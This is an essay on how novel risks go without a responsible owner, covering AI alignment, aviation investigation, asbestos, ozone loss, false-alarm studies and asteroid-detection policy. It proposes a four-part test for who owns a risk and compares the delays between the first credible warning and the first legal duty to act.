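# Who is responsible for a new risk: why AI alignment and other novel dangers start with no one in charge, and how people take them on

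## What it means for a risk to have an owner

An unowned risk is a danger that nobody has the job of dealing with. Many people may know about it, and a few may be working on it, but no person or organization has the duty, means and powers to prevent it, and nobody will have to answer for it if it happens. New risks can easily start out unowned because people mostly create jobs for the dangers they already know. Asteroid impacts, the thinning of the ozone layer, and AI alignment (the problem of keeping advanced AI systems to what people want) were all once unowned.

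Responsibility for investigating air crashes is clearly assigned. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* requires the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, to investigate every civil aircraft accident in the United States and establish its cause or probable cause. Congress adopted the current wording in 1994, based on a 1958 act, so the duty was already in force in 2000. That year, nobody had a comparable duty to investigate serious damage caused by an AI system behaving in ways its makers didn't intend, and no agency was required to try to prevent such damage.

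AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. Most of the difficulty comes from that last condition. Developers train a modern system instead of writing out its behaviour line by line. In one standard method, people rate the system's answers, and the system is then adjusted towards whatever the raters approve of. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. For Our Posterity's *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from about 2023, gives an example where they can't (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the board). A system that outdoes people at many tasks is helping to run a business, and it proposes a very complicated series of actions with computer code attached. If the plan is too complicated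 for anyone to follow, the managers can't tell whether it will break any laws, and people who can't detect bad behaviour can't reliably train it away. Researchers have proposed ways round this. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, describe one in which a second AI system attacks the first one's answer in a debate and a human judges who won, in the hope that the debate is easier to judge than the answer. They add that checking whether any such method has worked also gets harder as the systems improve.

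### A four-part test

In ordinary talk, someone who "owns" a problem might be in charge of it, or paying for it, or merely willing to take the blame. These come apart often enough that it helps to ask about them separately. No statute or textbook contains the test below. It is a home-made device for comparing cases, and one could cut the matter up differently. A risk has an owner if some person or body meets all four parts:

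1. A duty to deal with the risk falls on that body by name. An interest in the subject, or permission to look into it, is not enough.
2. The body has the means, in money and staff.
3. It has powers to prevent the harm (to forbid, to halt, to withdraw a licence) and not only to study it.
4. Someone answers for failure, by explaining it to outsiders or by suffering for it.

The NTSB has a duty to investigate accidents, though how firm a duty depends on the kind of accident. It must investigate every civil air accident, but it chooses which highway accidents to investigate. It also has means, though they may not be enough. The NTSB's *FY2027 Budget Submission* (2026) requests $145 million to pay for the equivalent of 445 full-time staff, plus $42 million in one-time money. The journalist Ryan Ewing reported that when the Board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, testified to a House committee, she had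 427 employees and almost 1,250 active investigations. That is nearly three investigations per employee, including employees who aren't investigators.

The Board lacks some of the powers an owner needs. The NTSB determines probable causes, issues safety recommendations and hears appeals against enforcement actions, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes those actions and issues aviation certificates. The FAA is also far bigger. Sean Broderick reports in *FAA Budget Request Is Slight Reduction From Current Year* that it requested $22.35 billion for fiscal 2027. That is about 120 times the NTSB's request, although much of it pays for air traffic control.

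The Board answers for failure in a fairly mild way. It must put each accident report in a free public database online. Since 2024 it has also had to explain to two congressional committees why a report isn't finished within two years of the accident, and then send them a progress report every 90 days until it is. The provision sets no further penalty for lateness, but it does require a named body to tell named people why it hasn't done its job.

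So the NTSB alone does not own aviation safety. The FAA comes closer, because it has the money and the powers, and federal law separately requires it to promote safe flight. Keeping the two apart is useful because it lets the Board conclude that the FAA's own mistakes contributed to a crash. The FAA belongs to the Department of Transportation, and under the U.S. Code the Secretary of Transportation may take part in an accident investigation but not in establishing the probable cause. A single body that did everything, including investigating itself, would fit the four-part test more neatly but would probably be worse at preventing crashes.

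AI alignment in 2000 does badly on all four parts, though not equally badly. Nobody had the duty. Individual writers had raised the worry, as they were free to do, and they were equally free to drop it. Nobody had means that came with the job, because there was no job. The paper that Harding and Kirk-Giannini credit with setting the early technical agenda of AI safety came out only in 2016, and even around 2023 the essay on For Our Posterity put the number of alignment researchers at about 300, against perhaps 100,000 people doing research on machine learning in general. (Both figures are rough; the larger one is a guess from attendance at a single conference.)

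General powers to act did exist in 2000. The head of any laboratory could stop a project, and a legislature could have passed a law. But nobody had the task of deciding when this particular danger called for those powers. The fourth part also existed to a small degree, since a company whose software injured people might have had to defend itself in an ordinary negligence suit. But the suit would have come after the injury, too late to be much use if the injury was very large.

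Calling this negligence would be unfair, because the systems of 2000 were nowhere near outdoing their supervisors across the board, and an alignment inspectorate would have had very little to inspect. But without an owner, nobody had the job of noticing when that changed. In 2026, some parts of the test are met in some places, and we should expect such mixed results from it in general. A body may have a duty but no power to do more than write reports, or it may have powers but be free to wait because it has no duty to use them.

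### Owning a problem, causing it and having to fix it

Sociologists use the word "ownership" differently. In *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981), Joseph Gusfield distinguished owning a public problem from having causal or political responsibility for it, three positions that people tend to confuse. The owner is the person or group with the authority to define the problem, whose description of what is wrong the public and the government listen to. Causal responsibility lies with whoever or whatever brought the problem on, and political responsibility lies with whoever has to do something about it.

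Gusfield's example was drink-driving. The usual account blames the driver, the "killer drunk", and so gives legislators, police and courts the obligation to act. But a crash after a night out also involves a road, a car that protects its occupants well or badly, and very possibly a bar that people can only reach by car. A different owner might have defined the problem around any of these, and the obligation would then have fallen on car makers or town planners. Gusfield wanted to understand how one account of the problem had come to seem like the only one. He did not deny that alcohol plays a part in crashes or that somebody should act. He also noticed that those obliged to act were not doing very much, since judges usually treated drink-driving lightly even though it was officially a serious offence.

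Ownership of a problem can change hands. An account on the website of The Communication Initiative, a communication and development network, traces how interest groups acquire the power to define and publicise a problem, and credits the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) with doing so from early 1981. According to the account, hardly anyone had identified drink-driving as a major social problem before then. That seems too strong, because Gusfield's book came out the same year and he already had laws, court practice and a body of research to critique. MADD more likely took over an existing problem from less vocal owners and drew much more public attention to it.

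MADD could not arrest a driver or set a legal limit for blood alcohol. It had staff and money, and it could define the problem, but it had neither the duty nor the powers that the four-part test requires. So a group can own a problem in Gusfield's sense even when no one owns the risk.

A contest of the kind Gusfield described is going on over AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a research project should count as AI safety whenever it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. They find that many researchers and organisations talk as if the field were about catastrophes from future systems, which pushes work on bias, privacy and misinformation to the margins. They think the field's boundary matters because it affects who gets funding, whom the public regards as an expert and whom politicians invite to speak.

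How AI safety is defined also affects who seems a candidate to own the risk. If it is largely about privacy and discrimination, existing regulators in many countries already have a duty to cover part of it, but if it means controlling systems that are more capable than their supervisors, no agency is obviously responsible. Alignment belongs to the field under either definition, but people who are thinking of the parts that have owners can much more easily overlook that alignment has none.

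### Remedial responsibility and the problem of many hands

Gusfield described how people in fact come to have obligations. Political philosophers ask who ought to have them, and use the term remedial responsibility for the duty to fix or prevent a bad situation, whoever caused it. A doctor on a plane may have a remedial responsibility towards a passenger with chest pains, even though she didn't cause them. The duty falls on her in particular, rather than equally on everyone aboard.

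The philosopher David Miller has done most to develop the idea, and he makes a strong claim about cases where nobody has yet been picked out. Where people are suffering and someone could relieve it, he writes in a passage that Brooks (2011), in *Rethinking Remedial Responsibilities*, quotes, "we are morally bound to hold somebody" responsible for doing so. On this view it is wrong to leave the post empty, quite apart from whether any particular person is wrong not to step forward. (How to choose the somebody is a separate and much more contested question, and Brooks thinks that Miller's own procedure for it has a flaw.)

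That passage concerns suffering that already exists, whereas an unowned risk has not yet harmed anyone. Miller (2008), in *Global Justice and Climate Change*, extends the idea to prevention. He argues that if the obligation to avoid dangerous warming falls on "human beings collectively", no one in particular has a defined obligation, and each person can excuse himself by passing it to someone else. He wants to give the obligation to states first and let each state divide the cost among its own citizens. He thinks it would be hopeless to give everyone on Earth an emissions target instead, because each person would have a reason to exceed it and no agency could stop them.

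Miller's choice of states as owners makes sense under the four-part test. Governments already have money, staff and the power to make factories cut their emissions, so he needs to define their duty. His proposal is weaker on answerability because he rejects a world government that would punish defaulters. He relies instead on monitoring and some trade pressure, and expects states mostly to keep to a bargain they think is fair as long as they see others keeping to it. Anyone who doubts that they will is likely to think the risk still has only a nominal owner.

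Miller's trap is a duty so widely spread that nobody in particular has it. Something similar happens inside organisations, even when people have defined jobs. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, named this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute in so many ways to what a government does that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result. He rejected the two usual solutions, blaming the person at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole, and Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, explains what is wrong with each. A political leader who ceremonially "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, and the search for others who were responsible often stops there. If only the organisation is to blame, then its members are either all equally guilty or all excused, whatever each of them did.

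Thompson prefers to hold individuals responsible, and he thinks this is possible more often than people suppose. A person is responsible for an outcome insofar as his acts or omissions helped to cause it and he acted neither under compulsion nor in ignorance. Much then depends on how the outcome is described. Probably nobody caused all the environmental harm from the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, but an investigator might well find out who failed to take the usual safety precautions in drilling the well. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse than it looks, because some kinds of fault are so common in organisations that a competent official should expect them. Even so, the blame that individuals fairly deserve does not account for all of the harm. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) raises a further difficulty, for cases where nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a learning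 machine has done. That difficulty arises after the machine has acted, whereas the ownership of a risk is about who must act beforehand.

Thompson would also use the investigation of one failure to prepare for the next, by naming particular people as overseers who must monitor how the organisation works and make or recommend changes. If they neglect this, it will be clear whom to blame for the next disaster, even if many people again contributed to it. He admits it is ironic to add more people when the problem is that too many are already involved.

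Thompson's cautionary example is the commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001. Its ten members wrote a 567-page report that deliberately blamed no individual. One of the co-chairs later explained that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission, which is quite possibly true. But the commission's most prominent diagnosis was a "failure of imagination", and Thompson points out that this is little help to anyone trying to redesign a particular office.

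The weak point in his proposal is the phrase "make or recommend", because an overseer who can only recommend is like the NTSB without an FAA to act on its recommendations. Thompson observes that before many organisational disasters, the people who knew about a defect may have lacked the power to fix it, while those with the power may not have known about it. He does ask that the people in charge of decisions get independence and information, but they would also need the authority to stop things. Otherwise, appointing them would mainly settle in advance who takes the blame.

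## How long earlier risks waited for someone to take charge

No one was responsible for AI alignment in 2000, but a short delay before someone takes charge of a new risk may do little harm. The more serious claim is that the delay usually lasts years or decades, while people who understand the risk publish warnings that nobody has a duty to act on. Testing this claim requires a way to measure the delay.

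The delay in this section runs from the first credible published warning to the first law, treaty or official order that gives some body a duty to act on that particular risk. A warning is credible if it offers evidence or a mechanism and comes from someone who has relevant expertise or has seen the harm first-hand. A duty to act meets only the first part of the four-part test, so the wait for a full owner may be much longer than the delay.

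### Asbestos in Britain

Asbestos is a fibrous, fire-resistant mineral that can be spun into yarn. Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, warned about its dust in the inspectorate's annual report for 1898. The particles had looked sharp and jagged under a microscope, and she reported that they were harmful wherever they hung in a workroom's air.

*Asbestos* (Gee and Greenberg, 2001) describes how little came of this for thirty years. In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government inquiry about a patient who had worked with asbestos for some fourteen years. The man had said he was the only one still alive of the ten people in the carding room when he started, but nobody checked his account. Murray also said that factories were now taking more trouble over dust, which made the disease less likely, and the inquiry did not recognise asbestos as a cause of industrial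 disease. The Factory Department made further inquiries in 1912 and 1917 and found too little evidence to act on. By 1918, however, American and Canadian insurers had seen enough evidence to refuse cover to asbestos workers.

Evidence built up quickly in the 1920s. In 1924, a pathologist told the inquest on Nellie Kershaw, who had worked in the spinning room of a Rochdale factory, that asbestos in her lungs had killed her. After a Glasgow health officer reported another case in 1928, Edward Merewether, a doctor in the inspectorate, examined 363 asbestos workers. About a quarter of them had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, as did 66% of those with at least twenty years in the job. He saw only people still well enough to work, so the true figures were probably higher. Regulations followed in 1931, 33 years after Deane's warning.

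Britain's 1931 asbestos regulations required manufacturers to control dust in parts of the production process, but didn't cover people who worked with the finished products, often in worse dust. Enforcement was also weak, with only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. Nobody had to answer for this until the 1970s, when a local MP's complaint led the Parliamentary Ombudsman to investigate one Yorkshire factory and severely criticise the inspectors. For about forty years, the inspectorate had a duty and some powers to control the risk but took little responsibility for doing so.

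Meanwhile, researchers were discovering that asbestos also caused cancer. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that long-serving Rochdale workers had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The company's directors had tried to suppress his findings. In 1960 a South African team linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. A few months' exposure seemed enough to cause it. Britain did not ban all asbestos until 1999. By then annual consumption had already fallen from about 165,000 tonnes in 1960 to 529 tonnes, according to the British Asbestos Newsletter.

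Asbestos kills people decades after they are exposed to it. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace regulator, estimates that it still kills around 5,000 people a year, according to UKATA's *HSE Latest Annual Work-related Fatalities* (2026). Weightmans' *Mesothelioma deaths continue to fall* reports 2,146 deaths from mesothelioma in 2024, down from an average of 2,508 a year between 2011 and 2020. HSE's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (2026) finds that men who worked in the building industry when it used a lot of asbestos remain most at risk. Many of them would have used asbestos products, and the 1931 regulations did not protect users.

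How many of these people an earlier ban would have saved is hard to know. Gee and Greenberg cite a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands some 34,000 victims, out of the 52,600 that its government expected between 1969 and 2030. (The estimate comes from a study for Greenpeace, which was hardly neutral, but 1965 is a reasonable date to choose, since most experts had accepted the link with mesothelioma by then.)

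In *Too little, too late?*, the historian Peter Bartrip (1998) thinks that much of the usual story is hindsight. He points out that the early warnings were brief and scattered. The 1899 report gave asbestos less than six lines in 536 pages. Standard medical works ignored it, the disease was easy to confuse with tuberculosis, and even in 1921 the industry employed only 3,762 people. On his account, there was no compelling evidence until the late 1920s, after which the government moved fast. The delay is seven years if counted from the Kershaw inquest, or three if counted from the 1928 inquiry.

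Bartrip is probably right that an inspector in 1898 could not have proved the case for regulation. But the evidence was thin partly because nobody had the job of collecting it. Deane wrote that only reliable comparative mortality statistics would be convincing proof, and that the inspectors lacked the time and opportunity to get them. A doctor's second-hand report of nine deaths in one room was not proof either, but it was a good reason to investigate. So it seems fair to say that nobody took charge of asbestos for 33 years, but harsh to say that officials ignored proof for that long.

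### Ozone loss

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because they hardly react with anything. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that this stability also made them dangerous. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules because the reactions don't use it up. The ozone layer absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

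In 1977 the U.S. Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate substances that it could reasonably expect to damage the ozone layer and so endanger health. This was three years after the theory was proposed, and nobody had yet observed any ozone loss. American regulators banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 but then did little about other uses, and in 1984 an environmental group sued the EPA for failing to carry out its duty. It would have been harder for asbestos workers in the 1950s to find an agency they could sue for failing to regulate.

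In 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. Models had not predicted this. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that at first required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by about the end of the century and was later tightened into a phase-out. The treaty came 13 years after the 1974 warning about CFCs. That was well under half the British delay over asbestos, even though getting many countries to agree is normally harder than regulating one industry at home.

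The Antarctic measurements help to explain the treaty but not the American law, which came eight years earlier. In 1974 the law's supporters had a mechanism that other chemists could check, proposed by recognised experts in a leading journal. They could also take it to the EPA, which already existed. And the harm threatened everybody, including legislators and their families, rather than a few thousand factory workers.

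Ozone loss was also easier to monitor, because scientists could measure it every spring, whereas asbestos diseases take ten to forty years to appear. By the time the effects of one level of asbestos dust were clear, factories had usually reduced it, and their owners could say the new level was safe. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna", and it made asbestos look like a problem of the past for most of the twentieth century.

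The manufacturers also behaved differently. A few chemical companies made most CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came out in favour of international limits in 1986, when it could hope to sell the substitutes. Asbestos producers, by contrast, formed cartels that worked to slow the spread of substitutes. Two cases are too few to show how much each of these differences mattered.

### Seven delays compared

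| Risk | First credible warning | First legal duty to act | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos (Britain) | 1898 | 1931: dust control in factories | 33 years |
| Ozone loss | 1974 | 1977 in the United States, 1987 by treaty | 3 or 13 years |
| Recombinant DNA (joining genes from different organisms) | 1973 | 1976: a condition of U.S. research grants, not a statute | 3 years |
| Asteroid impacts | 1980 | 2005: NASA must search for hazardous asteroids | 25 years |
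| Year 2000 problem (software that stored years as two digits) | 1971 | 1998: a U.S. presidential order | 27 years |
| Mirror bacteria (hypothetical bacteria made of mirror-image molecules) | 2024 | None specific to them | 2 years so far |
| AI alignment | 1960 | 2025: a partial duty on some developers in the European Union | 65 years |

The starting dates are the weakest part of this table. The one for AI alignment is the date of an essay in *Science* by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. He described the problem correctly, but it applied to hardly any machines that existed then. If we counted from 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the danger at book length in *Superintelligence*, the figure would be 11 years. The asteroid figure could be higher, because a few astronomers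 were writing about impacts in the 1940s.

The delays were shortest for recombinant DNA and ozone loss. In both cases, a body that already funded or regulated some of the people creating the risk could add a duty to its existing work. Seven cases chosen because they were interesting can't establish that pattern, though it may well be real, and they certainly can't establish how long it usually takes for someone to take charge of a new risk.

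### Two collections of ignored warnings

The European Environment Agency has published the best-known collection of such cases, *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*. The first volume (2001) has fourteen case studies, including asbestos and the ozone layer, and the second (2013) adds about twenty more. For the first, the editors chose well-known hazards whose effects people understood well enough by then to judge how governments had handled them. That volume's *Conclusions* says that regulators often ignored early warnings and even "loud and late" ones, with serious consequences that nobody had foreseen and that sometimes nobody could have. Among other things, it recommends long-term monitoring, listening to lay people and local observers as well as to specialists, and acting on reasonable grounds for concern without waiting for proof. All three would have helped with asbestos. Monitoring is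 the least likely of the three to happen because, as Gee and Greenberg observe, it rarely meets anyone's short-term needs and so requires an institution set up to do it.

*Warnings: Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes* (2017) is by Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism official, and R.P. Eddy, a former member of the National Security Council staff. They tried to work out how to recognise, before a disaster happens, an expert whose warning is right. (In Greek myth, Cassandra could see the future but no one believed her.) Their past cases include the marine scientist who warned that New Orleans's levees would not withstand a major hurricane and the accountant who went to regulators about Bernie Madoff's fraud.

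Clarke and Eddy derived a checklist from these cases, the "Cassandra coefficient", with 24 or so items under four headings. Clarke went through them in a video for Big Think:

- **The person.** A Cassandra is a recognised expert who works from data, has typically never predicted a disaster before, and feels personally responsible for giving the warning. Many become strident when people ignore them.
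- **The decision-maker.** Often there isn't one, or it isn't clear who could respond. Where there is one, that person usually has other plans and may not understand the science.
- **The issue.** People find it hard to accept a danger that is complex, enormous or unprecedented. Clarke's example is that they giggle when asked about asteroids.
- **The critics.** It is a good sign for a warning if the critics dismiss it without finding fault with the data.

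Clarke and Eddy then applied the checklist to living people, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has spent his career arguing that AI more intelligent than people will probably destroy humanity unless its makers build suitable values into it from the start. In an article based on the book, they asked whether he was "a modern-day Cassandra" and left the question open. They reported his view that waiting to see is fatal, because by the time anyone knows when such a system will arrive, it will be too late to act.

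Yudkowsky doesn't fit Clarke and Eddy's description of the person giving the warning very well. He had been predicting this disaster for many years, rather than noticing something alarming in data his own programme had collected. The other headings suit him better. The danger is enormous and without precedent, and Clarke and Eddy note that no international body can keep track of everyone trying to build such a system. But those features explain why people would ignore a warning whether it was true or false. Much of the checklist therefore can't be used to distinguish Yudkowsky from someone who is equally alarming but wrong.

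Bayesian Investor, a blogger who picks stocks for a living, raises a similar doubt in *Book review* (2018). The blogger says that thousands of people as competent as the book's banking Cassandra are always warning about some company, and that the good warnings differ too little from the bad ones for most to be worth following. When the blogger applied the checklist to the warnings about Madoff, one of the book's own successes, the result suggested giving them fairly low priority. The blogger also says that fewer than half of experts expected an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process of AI improving itself, within seventy years, though Clarke and Eddy claim in their AI chapter that nearly every expert does.

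Clarke's practical proposal depends less on the checklist. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, he calls for a National Warning Office close to the U.S. president, with a deliberately vague mandate to look for impending disasters that no part of government is addressing. The office would have no obvious power to act on the risks it found, so it would still need to persuade someone else to take them on. Even the sceptical blogger thinks it would be cheap enough to be worth trying.

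### The warnings that came to nothing

The main objection to both collections is that they start from warnings that proved right. After a disaster, one can usually find somebody who predicted it, but that person may have been right by chance. To learn how seriously to take warnings, one also has to count those that proved wrong. Clarke and Eddy give failed predictions a little space. The European Environment Agency's editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary but received none they considered suitable, so the first volume contains no false alarms.

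Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, went looking for them. They searched the literature, much of it by critics of regulation, and interviewed experts, and they assembled 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. A case was genuine only if regulators had taken measures against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk was not there. Four cases passed. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the agency's 2013 volume, list all 88, and a count of their list gives:

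| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Evidence still uncertain or in dispute | 32 |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The critics had claimed too much, counting asbestos in schools and the destruction of the ozone layer as false alarms. But the study's four out of 88 is how often regulators acted on a risk that wasn't real, and somebody deciding whether to believe a warning needs to know how often warnings are false. The 32 uncertain cases might go either way. If only the 28 real risks and the four false alarms count as settled, one in eight of the settled cases was false. The 11 alarms without regulation include the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. That claim was false, but the study doesn't count it as a false alarm because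 health agencies rightly refused to act on it.

The label "real" is also open to question. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objects that Hansen and colleagues applied it to some highly uncertain risks, for instance by treating disputed statistical associations as causes. His objection seems fair, since their real risks include monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that the U.S. Food and Drug Administration classes as generally recognised as safe. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but are confident that few would prove to be false alarms.

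The four that passed were a label warning that the sweetener saccharin might cause cancer, American reluctance to approve the irradiation of food, a decision in 1971 to plant extra corn against a blight that proved mild, and the swine flu campaign of 1976. In January of that year a dozen soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a virus that resembled the 1918 pandemic strain, and one died. By 24 March President Ford had announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. No pandemic came, but about 40 million people got the vaccine before officials suspended the programme over a possible link with a rare nerve disease. By then they had reports of 107 cases of the disease and six deaths.

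The response to influenza took two months rather than thirty years because someone was already responsible for it, but that speed also made the error more damaging. One member of the government's advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, but the committee never properly discussed this. Hansen and Tickner still think the decision to vaccinate was defensible given what people knew at the time, and that regulators worry too much about false alarms and too little about missed dangers. They also say that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers, but their evidence can't support that comparison because editors chose the list of missed dangers, while critics supplied the list of false alarms.

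A fair base rate would have to start from the warnings. A researcher could take a set of documents written before anyone knew the outcomes, note every warning that met a fixed standard of credibility, and follow each one for as long as the harm might take to appear. Old factory inspectors' reports would suit this. Asbestos was one of four dusty trades that the inspectors singled out in 1898, and Bartrip stresses that it was only one of many hazards in their reports. Accounts of asbestos don't cover what became of the others. Following them all would give the share of credible warnings that prove right and the share that go a long time before anyone takes charge. It would also include the risks that somebody dealt with promptly, which are rarely written about because no disaster followed. Some cases would be hard to classify, because when people act on a warning and nothing happens, either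 the danger was imaginary or the action worked, which is why people still argue about the Year 2000 problem.

Until someone does this work, we can't say that people usually neglect new risks. The known cases support only the claim that a deadly risk can go unaddressed for decades after a competent person has described it in print. Even a low base rate could justify giving someone the duty to investigate, because investigating costs much less than regulating. In 1906, an investigation would have meant sending an inspector to find out whether nine people from one carding room had really died.

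## Why official mandates miss a new risk: asteroid impacts

Public bodies tend to get their duties after something has gone wrong. Suppose a ferry sinks and sixty people drown. Their families and the newspapers ask whose job it was to inspect the ferry, and learn that it was nobody's. Legislators pass a law giving the job to an inspectorate and fund it in the next budget, and the inspectorate hires people who understand hulls. Harm leads to public demand, then to a law, a budget and a staff, and each step gives people a reason to take the next. A finance ministry that wants to cut spending on ferry inspectors has to consider how the families will react.

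Efforts to address a risk that hasn't hurt anyone yet tend to stall at the start, because there are no victims' families to press for action. Experts can ask for a law, but a legislator who ignores them will probably never hear about it from a voter. Legislators can act before harm appears, as the U.S. Congress did when it told regulators to deal with CFCs before anyone had observed a loss of ozone, but the pressure that victims normally supply has to come from somewhere else. No asteroid has destroyed a city in recorded history, yet the United States now has a law, a budget and a small office for dealing with asteroids. Getting all three took from 1980 to 2016, and the lack of victims caused trouble at the later steps as well as the first.

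### The tragedy of the uncommons

The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener gives a general account of why people neglect rare catastrophes in *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016). The name plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which each user of a shared resource gains by taking a little more until the resource is gone. A lecture abstract from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, also titled *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, points out that societies can overcome the ordinary tragedy by learning from experience. For instance, fishing communities can agree on quotas after they see the catch fall. People can't learn this way from a catastrophe that happens once in a hundred thousand years or leaves no survivors.

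Wiener gives three causes for the neglect. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of an example, and rare catastrophes don't come to mind. People also become numb to very large numbers of deaths, so a billion doesn't feel a thousand times worse than a million. Finally, fear of punishment makes officials and companies careful about everyday dangers, but that fear is weak when a disaster might leave no courts or voters to punish them.

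The public often worries more than experts do about familiar dangers, but Wiener expects the reverse for rare catastrophes. Asteroids fit this pattern only roughly. Six in ten Americans told the Pew Research Center that monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA. *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2025) cites this result as evidence of public interest. But it is easy to tell a pollster that NASA should watch for asteroids, and few people will change their vote over it. Martin France, who was a U.S. Air Force officer, observed in *Planetary Defense* (2000) that the people who will be harmed by an impact are not an identifiable constituency.

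The lack of survivors to punish negligent officials probably explains less here than Wiener's other two causes. Most of the asteroids NASA still has to find could wreck a region but not the world, so many angry survivors would remain. An official who neglects the danger can feel safe anyway, because he will almost certainly retire before an impact happens.

### From the dinosaurs to a search

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez and three colleagues argued in *Science* that an impact had caused the mass extinction that killed off the dinosaurs. They had found traces of extraterrestrial material in a thin layer of rock from that time. The astronomer David Morrison thinks the most important part was how small the object was. Morrison (2005) points out in *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids* that it had about a billionth of the Earth's mass and yet redirected evolution. If so, much smaller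 objects, which hit more often, might still ruin harvests worldwide. The geologist Gene Shoemaker raised the present-day danger at a NASA workshop that June.

Congress took ten years to respond. In 1989 an asteroid that no one knew existed passed within about twice the Moon's distance from Earth, and the press coverage led Congress to order two NASA workshops, one on finding asteroids and one on intercepting them. Morrison chaired the first. Its 1992 Spaceguard report proposed six new telescopes to look for asteroids more than a kilometre across, at a cost of about $300 million over 25 years. According to France, NASA bought no telescopes and provided less than $1 million, barely enough to keep the existing searches going.

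France blamed part of this on what he called the "giggle factor". Senior people in defence and science raised their eyebrows when anyone mentioned planetary defence, and even its supporters joked about it, though they would never have joked about an epidemic. France thought that several agencies would have liked the money and the credit, but each also had to consider the risk to its reputation of running a programme that people found funny, might never use in their lifetimes, and weren't sure would work.

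The mood changed in July 1994, when about twenty fragments of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and people watched on television and the internet. Within weeks the House science committee had asked NASA to catalogue every asteroid and comet over a kilometre wide whose orbit crosses the Earth's, and to finish within ten years. The Space Review's *US space policy and planetary defense* argues that without the comet, policy would have moved far more slowly, if at all. That seems right about the political interest, but the interest didn't quickly lead to many discoveries. France reports that astronomers knew of 188 large asteroids when a committee under Shoemaker published a cheaper search plan in 1995, and that they added only 40 in almost three years.

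The search sped up in 1998, mostly because of a new detector the Air Force had developed for its deep-space surveillance telescopes. A prototype in New Mexico turned out to be very good at detecting asteroids, and astronomers found over 110 more large ones in about two years. But the arrangement was fragile because finding asteroids wasn't the Air Force's job. Earlier in 1998, it had cut another asteroid search, on one of its telescopes in Hawaii, to six nights a month, as it was entitled to do.

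At a House hearing in May 1998, NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre wide within ten years. The subcommittee's chairman, Dana Rohrabacher, was annoyed that NASA hadn't funded the search properly but had found $50 million for a satellite to beam pictures of the Earth to the internet, an idea of Vice President Gore's. He suggested that it might be useful for watching the planet "being pulverized by asteroids". (Two Hollywood films about impacts came out that summer, which may have helped too.)

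If the 1998 goal counts as a duty, the delay since the Alvarez paper was 18 years, rather than the 25 that a strict legal test gives. The search for large asteroids went well. NASA reached its goal of finding 90% of them in 2011, three years late, after spending only a few million dollars a year for most of that time. None of the objects it found appears to be on a collision course. Once astronomers have calculated an asteroid's orbit, they can usually rule out an impact for the next century or so, which removes most of the risk that people had reason to worry about.

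### A law without a budget

On 30 December 2005 Congress gave NASA a much harder task. Under the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act, NASA had until 2020 to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across. An object of that size could destroy a large region. Estimates of how often one arrives vary a good deal. NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014) gives NASA's figure of once in about 5,000 years, while Holdren (2013), in *Prepared Statement By OSTP Director Holdren at a House Hearing*, puts the chance at about 1 in 30,000 a year. (John Holdren was President Obama's science adviser and ran the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.)

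The act didn't provide any money. For the next five years, the search ran on less than $4 million a year, about 0.02% of NASA's spending (Dreier, 2019, *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*). NASA's headquarters staff spent more than that on travel. By 2010 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, had concluded that NASA would miss the deadline for lack of resources, and it did.

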